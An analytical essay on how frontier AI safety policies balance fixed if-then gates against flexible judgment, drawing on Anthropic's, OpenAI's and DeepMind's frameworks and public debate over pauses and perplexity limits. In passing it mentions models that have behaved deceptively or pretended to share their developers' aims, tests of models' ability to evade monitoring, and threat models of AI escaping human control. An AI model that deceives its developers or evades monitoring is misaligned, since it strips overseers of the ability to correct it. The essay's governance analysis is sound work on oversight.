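# Fixed gates or flexible judgment: fitting AI safety processes to the pace of capability change

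## What frontier safety policies do, and what makes one rigid or adaptive

A frontier safety policy sets out how a company that builds the most capable AI models will assess and limit severe risks from them. These policies usually cover biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI systems that speed up AI research or escape human control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if it causes economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dates from September 2023 (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI followed that December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares the policies of twelve companies, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI.

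Companies began writing these policies voluntarily, and governments have since taken up the idea. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes a European code of practice and laws in California and New York that call for such policies. OpenAI now publishes a separate document for its legal duties, though OpenAI (2026) still calls the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach.

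A company has to decide how much of such a policy to fix in advance and how much to leave to judgment at the time. The choice is harder when capabilities change quickly. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive announced a pause in the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up with development (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, 2026). A pause like that can result from a rule written years earlier or a decision made the same week.

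### From test to safeguard

The core of every policy is a promise that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will have certain protections in place before going further. OpenAI's framework is a convenient example because it describes each step.

The company starts with a threat model, an account of how an ability could lead to severe harm. From this it derives capability thresholds, which are described levels of model ability that call for stronger safeguards. OpenAI uses two levels, "High" for a model that significantly increases an existing risk and "Critical" for one that opens a route to severe harm with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives a novice, someone with only a basic technical background, meaningful help toward making a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what that person could do using the tools of 2021.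 It reaches Critical if it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could carry out the whole engineering process through connected laboratory equipment without human intervention.

Evaluators can't safely test weapon-making directly, so they use automated sets of questions and tasks as proxies. The company decides beforehand which scores count as a warning sign. Evaluators test a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best available supporting software, because a determined attacker would look for ways around refusals. OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on the model's ability, since people keep finding ways to get more out of a model after release. Slower studies, such as laboratory trials or probing by outside experts, can supplement the automated scores.

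The results go to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, which decides whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, staff prepare a second report on the safeguards: misuse filters, monitoring of users, restricted access, and protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). The panel judges whether these reduce the risk enough and makes a recommendation. The company's leadership then decides, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that on August 7, 2026, the company could not rule out Critical cyber ability in its upcoming Astra model and paused some internal work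 on it.

### Three meanings of "rigid"

People may call a policy rigid because its wording is precise, because consequences follow automatically once a model crosses a threshold, or because the text is hard to change. These properties are easy to confuse, but a policy can have any one of them without the others.

Precise wording leaves little to interpret. Anthropic's first policy set a three-month interval between evaluations, so the company could report in 2024 that it had overrun the interval by three days. A threshold can include numbers and still be ambiguous. In February 2026, Anthropic described one threshold as AI that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one year. Readers noticed that "progress" could mean either AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

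OpenAI attached an automatic consequence to its Critical threshold. It committed to halt further development of a model at that level until it had specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. This is close to a fixed gate, a rule set in advance that stops training or release until the company meets a stated condition. But OpenAI decides whether a model has reached Critical by "holistic judgment" of all the evidence, and it left itself to write the standard for ending the halt later, so it has discretion over both when the halt starts and when it ends. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism, that the sections on safeguards commit the company to little because they rarely state how confident it must be that the safeguards work.

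Google DeepMind recently added a milder consequence. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes Tracked Capability Levels, which models reach before the more serious Critical Capability Levels. When a model reaches a tracked level, the company must do a "proportionate" round of assessment and mitigation, but it decides how much is needed.

Difficulty of revision concerns the policy as a whole. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026 alone. A version count shows how often a company revises its policy, which is not quite the same as how easily it could. A strict gate that a company can rewrite at will may restrain it less than a vague commitment that it can change only with an outsider's consent. A policy can also go unrevised without being hard to amend. In April 2025, OpenAI expected to update its framework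 again before any model reached Critical. When OpenAI's *Path to Astra* placed Astra at that level in September 2026, the update had not appeared.

### The parts a company can fix or leave open

A company makes separate choices about at least six parts of its policy, so a policy is rarely rigid throughout in any of these senses.

| Part | Fixed in advance | Left open |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | OpenAI: AI produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | OpenAI: "meaningful" help to a novice |
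| Test | OpenAI: warning scores chosen beforehand for automated tests | OpenAI: any further study the advisory panel requests |
| Safeguard | Anthropic, 2024: a named security standard | OpenAI: whatever "sufficiently" minimizes the risk |
| Timetable | Anthropic, 2023: evaluations at three-month intervals | OpenAI: "periodic" review of the risks it tracks |
| Decision-maker | OpenAI: a panel recommends, leadership decides | No named person or body (hypothetical) |
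| Revision procedure | An outside body must approve each change (hypothetical) | Anthropic: the company amends as it learns and logs the changes |

A company can fix who decides and leave the decision open. Anthropic moved in this direction in April 2026, when it authorized its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the company's board, to request outside review of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. This fixes part of the procedure but leaves the judgment to the people who carry it out.

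A company can also loosen a safeguard without rewriting its policy if the policy has an escape clause, which lets the company relax a rule in stated circumstances. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it rigorously confirms that another developer has released a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that the change would not meaningfully increase overall risk, must announce the change, and must remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions are fairly specific, but applying them takes considerable judgment, especially in estimating overall risk.

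### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish precise rules, such as a speed limit of 65 miles per hour, from open-ended standards, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed. A company could write the same biological-weapons threshold in either form, as in this pair with invented figures.

As a rule: *Before release, the company runs a trial with 100 volunteers who have one year of university biology. Half use the model and half use only the internet to plan a harmless stand-in task. If the model group scores at least 50% higher, the company withholds the model until its misuse filter blocks 99% of a fixed set of 2,000 prohibited requests.*

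As a standard: *The company does not release a model that gives novices meaningful help in making a biological weapon, unless its safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk.*

Both versions automatically stop the release when their condition is met, but they differ in how the company determines whether it is met. Under the rule, two reviewers with the same trial data will reach the same verdict, and an outsider can check it. But a model with a 49% advantage passes, and so does one whose real danger lies in help that the stand-in task did not cover. Under the standard, reviewers can consider these problems, but they can also disagree in good faith, and a company eager to release can lean toward the convenient interpretation. OpenAI's High threshold for biology is much closer to the standard.

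Louis Kaplow, a legal scholar at Harvard, analyzed the economics of this choice in *Rules Versus Standards* (1992). He distinguishes the two by timing, with lawmakers giving a rule its content before people act and judges giving a standard its content afterwards. Rules take more work to write because lawmakers must decide once, in advance, what counts as dangerous or unreasonable. Standards take more work to apply because the people bound by them and the people judging them must work that out in each case.

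The better choice then depends on how often similar cases come up. Suppose a rule takes F more weeks of work to write than a standard, and each case takes c more weeks to decide under the standard. Over n cases, the rule takes less work in total when n × c is greater than F. If the trial-based rule above took 60 extra weeks of expert work to design, and each model took six more weeks to judge under the standard, the rule would save work overall from the eleventh model onward. This holds only if the cases are alike in the respects the rule covers, so the effort of writing a detailed rule is wasted if each new model raises a different problem.

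For a safety policy, n is roughly the number of models a company judges before the threshold goes out of date. Faster progress can raise n by making releases more frequent, which favors rules. OpenAI observed in 2025 that it could deploy improved models more often than ever, and it turned to automated tests that could keep up. But faster progress also makes thresholds go out of date sooner, and each rewrite repeats the work of drafting. If releases become twice as frequent while thresholds last half as long, n stays the same, so speed alone doesn't determine whether rules are the better choice.

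Anthropic has also found it hard to apply a standard. In February 2026 it reported that it was becoming harder to rule out confidently that a model had crossed its threshold for automating AI research, and that doing so required assessments "more subjective than we would like." The company had already partly avoided this problem by adding what was, in effect, a simpler trigger. It had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, whether or not that model had crossed the threshold.

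Kaplow's analysis needs care here because it concerns laws that officials apply to other people. A company with a voluntary safety policy writes the text, has to obey it, and usually judges its own compliance. Adding up drafting and decision costs does not capture the company's temptation to read its own standard generously.

### Structure and environment

Organization researchers study the company rather than the text of its policy. Contingency theory holds that the best structure for an organization depends on its circumstances, especially on how uncertain its environment is. Tom Burns and G. M. Stalker, in *The Management of Innovation* (1961), distinguished mechanistic organizations, with fixed roles, written rules and hierarchy, from organic ones, with loose roles, sideways communication and local judgment. They held that the mechanistic type suits stable conditions and the organic type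 suits changing ones. Applied to frontier safety policies, this would favor judgment when capabilities change quickly, but that is an inference from other settings, and there may be no direct test on frontier developers. Some research does examine AI risk management inside organizations. For example, McGee (2024), in the exploratory study *Approaching Emergent Risks*, interviewed nine practitioners at British financial organizations, but these adopt AI systems rather than build frontier models.

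### The policies in force

Anthropic (2026) lists version 3.4 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, effective July 8, 2026, as current. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is at version 2, from April 2025. OpenAI undertook to revise it in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) but had not visibly replaced it by early November. The latest listed version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is 3.1, published on April 17, 2026.

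## The case for fixed gates

The case for gates goes back to METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published when the organization was called ARC Evals. METR asked each developer to state in advance which dangerous capabilities would make it unsafe to keep building stronger models, what protections it needed until then, and how it would test for warning signs. The developer would also say whether it was prepared to pause if a model passed the limit before the protections were ready, and how outsiders could verify that it kept to the plan.

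METR expected this to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium on AI development and to people who thought it was too early to worry. If the tests are accurate, development stops when dangerous capabilities appear and continues when they don't, so both groups can agree on the rule even if they disagree about the future. Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, made a similar argument in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He called the idea "evaluation-gated scaling" and preferred it to general calls for a pause because it was concrete.

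Holden Karnofsky, who had helped to develop these ideas, set out their general form in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). An if-then commitment, the core of a safety policy, is a promise to have certain protections in place if a model gains a certain capability, and to delay development or release if they are not ready. Karnofsky calls the triggering capability the tripwire. In his main example, it is the ability to advise a malicious person well enough to give them a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophic weapon. The company may then offer the model only if a determined user would reliably fail to get that advice, and store it only if terrorists would be very unlikely to steal the weights. A company that cannot do both should not even keep such a model.

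Supporters give four main reasons for making such commitments in advance. The pressure to go ahead is greatest when the decision is due, outsiders can check a gate, a gate forces the company to prepare early, and a shared threshold helps companies and governments coordinate.

### The gates in Anthropic's 2023 policy

Anthropic built the first version of its policy around gates of this kind. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for handling dangerous organisms, and placed its own models at level 2. A model would reach level 3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it completed half the tasks in a test of whether it could copy itself and survive without human help. Before training a level 3 model, Anthropic had to make its security strong enough that criminals and terrorist groups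 were unlikely to steal the weights. Before releasing one, it had to have leading experts try and fail to extract dangerous help from it.

Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever it could build stronger models faster than it could meet these requirements. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement for the British government, the company called this promise "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the policy.

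Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold rise in effective compute (training computation adjusted for better algorithms), and every three months to catch improvements from fine-tuning and new tools. Because a model could become dangerous between tests, the company aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that its tests would give a warning well below the level it considered dangerous.

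Suppose that level is 60 units of effective compute. With a sixfold buffer, the tests give a warning from 10 units upward. A model that narrowly passes at 9.9 units faces its next test by 39.6 units, where it triggers the warning before reaching 60. With only a threefold buffer, the warning would start at 20 units, and a model that passed at 19.9 might not face another test until 79.6, well past the danger level. The buffer therefore has to be larger than the interval between tests. How much calendar time it provides depends on how fast effective compute grows.

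If a test gave a warning and the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would activate them and continue. If they weren't ready, it would pause training and investigate. If the test had been too cautious, the company would write a better one and update the policy before resuming. If the model was close to the next level, the company would keep training paused until the measures were in place. If the model had already passed that level, Anthropic would lock down access to the weights at once, and its executives would meet to decide whether to delete them.

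These gates still left a good deal to judgment, because the policy fixed the order of events more firmly than the content of each requirement. Anthropic itself decided whether a test had been too cautious. It had not yet defined level 4 but promised to do so before training its first level 3 model, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it."

### Pressure at the moment of decision

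A company writes a gate while a pause is still a remote possibility. By the time a model reaches the gate, the company has paid for the training, customers are waiting, and a rival may be weeks behind. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to pause even if rivals did not. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* includes a reaction from Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, who wrote that the whole point of a commitment is that people can rely on it when conditions are unfavorable.

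Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan is time-inconsistent if it is the best plan when its maker adopts it but the maker will later prefer to drop it. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott give the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government that wants nobody to live there announces that it will not build flood defenses. If people believe the announcement, they stay away. But once houses are standing, protecting them is the better choice, so the government builds the defenses. People foresee this and build anyway. The government ends up with the result it wanted to avoid, even though it weighs the costs correctly at every step.

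The same thing can happen to a safety policy. In an invented example, a company that pauses at a threshold loses 20 in revenue and competitive position but avoids 15 of harm from accidents and lawsuits. Promising in advance to pause gains it another 8, because staff, customers and regulators trust it more. If it promises and then pauses, it gains 23 and loses 20, which leaves it 3 better off than if it did neither, so it makes the promise. But by the time the model reaches the threshold, the company already has the 8. Pausing would now gain it 15 and lose it 20, so it prefers to break the promise. If staff, customers and regulators expect this, they withhold their trust from the start, and the company loses the chance to come out 3 ahead.

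Better judgment doesn't solve this problem, because the company in the example calculates correctly both times. It needs something that would make it lose more than 5 by breaking the promise, such as a fine, a contract or serious damage to its reputation.

Anthropic's critics think it did receive something like the 8. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, reported that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast. Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote that the company had used its commitments to recruit safety-minded staff, to dismiss critics, and to argue for voluntary measures when governments were more willing to regulate. Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee whose reply Mowshowitz also reprinted, disputed parts of this but accepted that the policy had played some role in recruitment, and that the company and many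 of its employees had made the commitments sound more ironclad than they were.

The example counts only the harm that falls on the company. If the same accident would cause a loss of 500 to the rest of the world, a pause is worthwhile for society throughout the example, whether or not it is worthwhile for the company. That is a reason for someone outside the company to enforce the gate.

A company may also drop a promise because the facts have changed. If stronger competition raises the cost of a pause from 20 to 30, the 23 no longer outweighs it, and a company that had foreseen this would not have made the promise. Anthropic has given this kind of explanation, citing its rivals and a political climate less favorable than it had expected. Outsiders will find it hard to tell this apart from temptation, since in both cases the company abandons its promise just as keeping it becomes expensive.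 It would help if someone other than the company decided whether circumstances had really changed.

### Checking and preparing

Outsiders can check a precise gate more easily than a case-by-case judgment, so even a gate based on a flawed number can help. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) argues that a limit based on a concrete measurement is harder to game than a promise to write a convincing argument that a model is safe.

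A gate also sets a point at which people have to pay attention. Chris Painter of METR worried that without clear thresholds, dancould rise slowly without ever setting off an alarm, and compared this to boiling a frog. *Retroactive If-Then Commitments* shows how expectations can shift by imagining a commitment, written in 2020, to pause if AI systems behaved deceptively or pretended to share their developers' aims. Models have since done these things or come close, and development has continued. A threshold written down early would at least have made companies explain why they were crossing it. But the essay concedes that nobody knows what safeguards would be appropriate, so a company that had paused would not have known what it needed in order to resume.

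Two things reduce the advantage that fixed gates are easier for outsiders to check. First, the tests may be poor. METR warned in 2023 that evaluations were a very new science, and that nobody could be sure of building tests that caught early signs of danger without constant false alarms. If the test behind a gate is poor, outsiders can confirm that the company followed the rule but not that the model is safe. Second, outsiders with enough access can check judgments too. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announced plans to bring in independent evaluators and give them access comparable to that of the company's own risk assessment teams.

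One argument for fixed gates is that they help companies prepare in the years before a model reaches one. A company that expects to reach a tripwire by a certain date can work backward to the staff and money it needs for safeguards. Karnofsky's Carnegie Endowment paper quotes Anthropic as saying that its security, trust and safety, and other teams had to "greatly ramp up hiring" to have a reasonable chance of meeting the level 3 requirements in time. Karnofsky hoped that companies would compete to develop good safeguards if they could not release powerful models without them.

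In 2023 Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. In the invented example, such planning might cut the cost of pausing from 20 to 14. The benefit of 15 alone would then justify a pause, so the company would no longer be tempted to break its promise.

Anthropic put level 3 safeguards in place while its gates were in force, and it says the policy encouraged stronger safeguards. That is the company's own account, and it might have built some of them anyway for commercial or legal reasons. Mowshowitz fears that Anthropic will invest less in safeguards now that it no longer has to stop when they are missing. He argues that the company does not risk the same embarrassment with a list of goals.

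### Coordinating on a shared line

A company that pauses alone gives its rivals time to overtake it. If several companies have agreed on the same threshold for pausing, each can stop with more confidence that the others will too. *Coordinated Pausing* examines a scheme in which developers would pause together when one of them discovers sufficiently dangerous capabilities in a model. METR hoped that companies would try out tests and thresholds voluntarily and that government regulators would eventually adopt the ones that worked.

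On November 30, 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, proposed that the leading companies share evolving limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence. A company would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. OpenAI suggested measuring progress toward the limits with perplexity, which its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had recommended earlier that month.

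Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, with lower values indicating better predictions. At each point in a passage, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Researchers take the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the token that actually came next, and average this over the passage to get the model's loss. Perplexity is *e* raised to the power of the loss. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options.

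Pachocki suggested that developers agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. This is an if-then commitment based on a general measure of AI ability rather than a specific danger such as help with weapons. Anthropic had already used a similar measure in 2023, when it gave loss as an example of how to track effective compute. But it used effective compute to decide when to test a model, and the test results to decide whether to stop.

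Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and offered to work on shared measures, but gave three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. The main drawback is that developers measure loss after pretraining, in which a model learns from large amounts of text, but before reinforcement learning, in which they reward it for good answers and actions, so the measurement misses any progress made in the later stage.

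*Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), from the Chinese outlet 凤凰网科技, reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic scores their overall capability at 127 and 142.5. It also reports that GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores only 137, against o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped the weaker model first. Kaplan also argued that developers could make the loss look worse without weakening the model, at almost no cost. And a limit on pretraining alone would push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce models that act against their developers' intentions.

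OpenAI's own data support the same conclusion. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) noted that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little on this measure, although they are almost three years apart. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 would have allowed nearly all of the progress between them, including OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length. The comparison is rough because OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens between the two models and may not have corrected for this.

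Larsen and colleagues give an extreme example of gaming, in which a developer trains a highly capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give zero probability to any token containing it, so its perplexity on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would spot that trick, but they might miss subtler ones, and it may not always be clear what counts as cheating. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods that the limit stopped them from using. If a company then broke the limit, or others agreed to relax it, capabilities could jump. They still support the proposal, provided a reasonable third party judges compliance, because it would slow development and could be the start of a broader standard.

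Kaplan would add measures of a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research. More measures would make the limit harder to evade, but someone would have to decide what to do when only some of them pass their limits. Companies could keep the gate fixed by agreeing to stop when any measure passes its limit, though they would then stop more often for false alarms.

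### Gates that their authors can rewrite

The main objection to voluntary gates is that the company that writes one can also remove it. Anthropic's 2023 policy made this harder by requiring the board to approve any change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, and the company to publish the change before it took effect. The company could still remove a gate openly, but it would have been difficult to do so quietly. In the invented example, these requirements helped only if they imposed a penalty of more than 5 for breaking the promise.

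Critics of the 2026 revision did not necessarily want to keep the old gates. Habryka called the original policy "obviously unworkable" and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it, but wanted the company held to account for breaking its word. Mowshowitz also preferred that Anthropic drop a commitment openly rather than silently, and observed that almost nobody wanted the company to keep one purely because it had made it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime critic of AI companies, wrote that whenever they promise an expensive safety measure for later, "they renege as soon as the bill comes due," though he could recall one exception.

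If Yudkowsky is right, companies face the temptation that gates are meant to counter, but they will not keep to gates they write for themselves. That favors gates that someone else enforces. METR took this view from the start, writing in 2023 that it expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient and did not intend them as a substitute for regulation.

Escape clauses raise a similar difficulty, though there is a good reason to have them. If only careful companies stop, less careful ones take the lead, and the world may be no safer. Karnofsky suggested a clause that would release a company from its commitments if a developer not bound by them came close to building more capable models. Other versions differ in what triggers them and what the company must do to use them.

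| Clause | When the company may relax the gate | What it must do |
|---|---|---|
| METR's proposal, 2023 | Risks from other developers are unacceptably high, and it has exhausted other ways to prevent them | Tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its own scaling is no longer safe |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Extreme emergency, such as a rogue state about to cause a global catastrophe | Consult governments and publish its reasons as far as possible |
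| Anthropic, version 2 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards and poses a serious risk | Acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own, and press the US government to regulate |

Anthropic's two clauses on other companies' models differ greatly. In 2023 the company refused to take the danger from those models into account when it measured the danger from its own, because it feared a race to the bottom. Version 2 of its policy used marginal risk, the risk a company's model adds to what other companies' models already pose. By that measure, Anthropic's model would add little risk if a rival's unprotected model were already available. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has been willing since February 2026 to reach a threshold first unless its rivals have explicitly committed to hold back.

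A clause that applies when a rival is "about to pass" a threshold can easily undo the coordination that gates are supposed to provide. Two companies might each be willing to wait if the other did. But if each sees the other nearing the threshold and expects it to go ahead, both can invoke the clause without breaking their policies. This is most likely when several companies are close together, which is also when a shared pause would be most valuable.

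METR's version is harder to abuse because using it means telling employees and regulators that the company's work poses an immediate risk of catastrophe, which few executives would want to do. Such a narrow clause may even make a gate more credible, since people have little reason to believe a company that promises to stop in every situation.

OpenAI's proposal has a similar weakness. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that the limits could loosen as human capabilities and confidence in safety techniques grow. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is too harsh if someone independent decides when the evidence justifies a higher limit, but Larsen and colleagues point out that Pachocki did not say who would decide.

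Anthropic's experience suggests that damage to its reputation is too weak a penalty on its own. The company expected criticism for dropping its promise and dropped it anyway. But this is only one case, and the gates had been in place for more than two years. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever made a long and costly pause. The halt to general releases that the company announced on November 30 may yet become one.

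A company could make its gates stronger and still keep the right to revise them. For example, it could rule that no change applies to a model already in training, so that it always decides on new rules before it knows which model they will stop. An outsider would still have to hold it to that rule. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, now wants the law to impose at least one limit, a speed limit to keep AI from taking over its own improvement entirely.

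## The case for flexible judgment

Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 paper set out the general form of if-then commitments, later led the rewrite that removed the promise to pause from Anthropic's policy. He joined the company full-time in January 2025 and began pushing for the change the next month. When version 3.0 came out in February 2026, he published his own reasons in a blog post alongside Anthropic's official announcement. He still wanted companies to have safety policies, but he had come to think that binding promises about the future are harder to get right than he had expected and that bad ones do real damage.

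Karnofsky was defending his employer and his own work, and much of his evidence comes from inside the company, where outsiders can't check it. But he admits some of the company's mistakes, including giving people the impression that the old policy was more binding than it was.

### When a commitment turns out to be wrong

A rigid commitment makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later, as long as the company correctly predicted what that would be. If it predicted badly, the commitment makes it harder to do the right thing. Karnofsky concludes that the less sure companies are of what to promise, the more reluctant they should be to bind themselves.

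Fixed commitments go out of date sooner when capabilities change quickly. If each new generation of models has a 10% chance of making a sound commitment obsolete, the chance that the commitment is still sound after seven generations is 0.9⁷, or about 48%. If generations arrive twice as fast, the chance falls to 48% in half the time. The 10% figure is invented, and the argument supports commitments with an early expiry date as much as it supports having no commitments.

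Karnofsky's main example is computer security. The old policy led Anthropic to concentrate on preventing theft of model weights, partly by limiting how much data could leave its systems. He considers those limits a reasonable bet, but worries that the company neglected many smaller improvements that would have protected it against a wider range of attacks. A three-month testing cycle also forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of thorough ones, according to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

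Karnofsky also expects that people who find a rule unreasonable will follow its letter and neglect its purpose, and that they may come to resent safety work in general. He gives no example of Anthropic staff doing this, but he does describe confusion about what one rule meant. Some people thought the level 3 security standard required protection even against skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, a goal he considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it didn't cover sophisticated insiders, in which case Anthropic could probably have met it without some of its most demanding controls.

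### The zone of ambiguity

The 2023 gates depended on tests that could show whether a model had crossed a threshold. Anthropic found that its models could instead spend a long time in a "zone of ambiguity," where the evidence doesn't show whether the risk is low or high. In biology, its models pass most of the tests the company can run quickly, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But passing those tests doesn't show that a novice could make a weapon with their help. A large laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time it finished.

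Anthropic turned on stronger safeguards in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. More than nine months later, Karnofsky wrote that the company still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high.

This is a problem because the old policy needed each threshold to serve two purposes. It had to make the company act before its models became dangerous, and give the company evidence that would persuade governments and rivals to act too. On an imaginary danger scale from 0 to 100, tests might be able to rule out serious danger below 40 and demonstrate it above 80. A company that stops at 40 acts in time but can't convince anyone else, while one that waits until 80 has convincing evidence but may already have released several dangerous models. Karnofsky now thinks it was a mistake to expect a single threshold to serve both purposes.

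A company could still fix its line at 40 and require safeguards whenever it can't show that the risk is low. Anthropic in effect did this in 2025, and it says the burden was reasonable. This becomes difficult when the only adequate safeguard is to stop development for months or years, since the company might then have to stop over a danger that nobody can demonstrate. The zone of ambiguity is therefore a better argument against attaching a severe consequence to one line than against having fixed lines at all.

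Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research has the same problem, even though it contains a number. One way to meet it is for AI to help double the pace of progress. If a normal year multiplies effective compute by 9, a doubled year multiplies it by 9 × 9, or 81. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of 2, while METR calculated 1.97 from figures in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the threshold by July 15, though most of the relevant researchers at both organizations leaned toward thinking they had not. A gate at exactly 2 would have made a major decision depend on a difference of about 0.03.

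### The cost of declaring a threshold crossed

Under the old policy, Anthropic might have had to pause or slow down if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. Karnofsky thought this could be extremely damaging to the company and bring little public benefit. He felt enormous pressure to conclude that Anthropic's models lacked the relevant abilities, or that its safeguards would be strong enough in time. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions as a result, but he wanted to remove the pressure.

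Even an honest company has reason to want more evidence before taking a more expensive step. Suppose overlooking a real danger would cost a company 100. If declaring a threshold crossed costs 5, because the company only has to improve its filters, the declaration is worthwhile once the chance of danger exceeds 5%. If it costs 60, because the company has to pause, the chance must exceed 60%. A stricter consequence can therefore delay the warning that the threshold was meant to provide.

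The pressure arises because the company that makes the finding also bears the burden that follows from it. Anthropic reduced that burden, but it could instead have kept the gate by letting someone else make the finding. Karnofsky supports outside review but considers it hard to arrange. Many Anthropic employees have friends in the AI safety community and could become major donors to the nonprofits best placed to review the company. An unreasonable reviewer could also do a lot of harm, since Anthropic would struggle to answer criticism in public without revealing confidential details.

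On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its automated research threshold. Zinner found no separate announcement on the company's news or policy pages, and reports that the company based its conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. This fits Karnofsky's argument, since the company was willing to declare a threshold met based on a forecast once doing so no longer risked a pause. But its models had also improved a great deal since February, so it might have made the same declaration under the old policy.

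Anthropic has also published unwelcome findings about its safeguards. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes how the company's August risk report disclosed the lapse and revised its February verdict for the worse. The lapse had lasted eleven months before the company noticed it, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the risk report. The risk report also raised the company's rating of the risk from misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend) from "very low" to "low."

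### Goals a company can reach

Karnofsky credits the old policy with a partial success. He believes it made Anthropic's models much harder to jailbreak, or trick into giving prohibited help, on chemical and biological weapons. Researchers had to develop classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous exchanges. Other teams had to build the classifiers into the company's products, keep them fast and inexpensive to run, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and decide who should get exemptions. Many of these people had other priorities, but the policy made it clear to all of them that the company had publicly committed itself to the goal. Karnofsky is unsure, though, whether the goal deserved all that effort.

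The next level up didn't motivate people in the same way. It would probably have required Anthropic to protect its model weights from state-backed attackers, and the company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would reach the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in that time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or severely restricting the use of the models. Anthropic cites a report in which the research organization RAND calls the highest of its own security standards "currently not possible." Staff could either try projects that would probably fail or make gradual improvements and hope the requirement would not apply soon.

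He concludes that companies should set ambitious but achievable goals, just as a runner goes faster by aiming for a personal record than for a world record. The goals also have to be worth achieving, since a company can work hard on a safeguard that turns out not to matter much.

Supporters of gates think a company builds safeguards because of the threat of having to stop. Karnofsky thinks most of the old policy's influence came from a publicly declared goal that the leadership supported, so anyone who endangered it had to explain themselves. Anthropic had both the threat and the goal between 2023 and February 2026, so its record from that period can't settle the disagreement.

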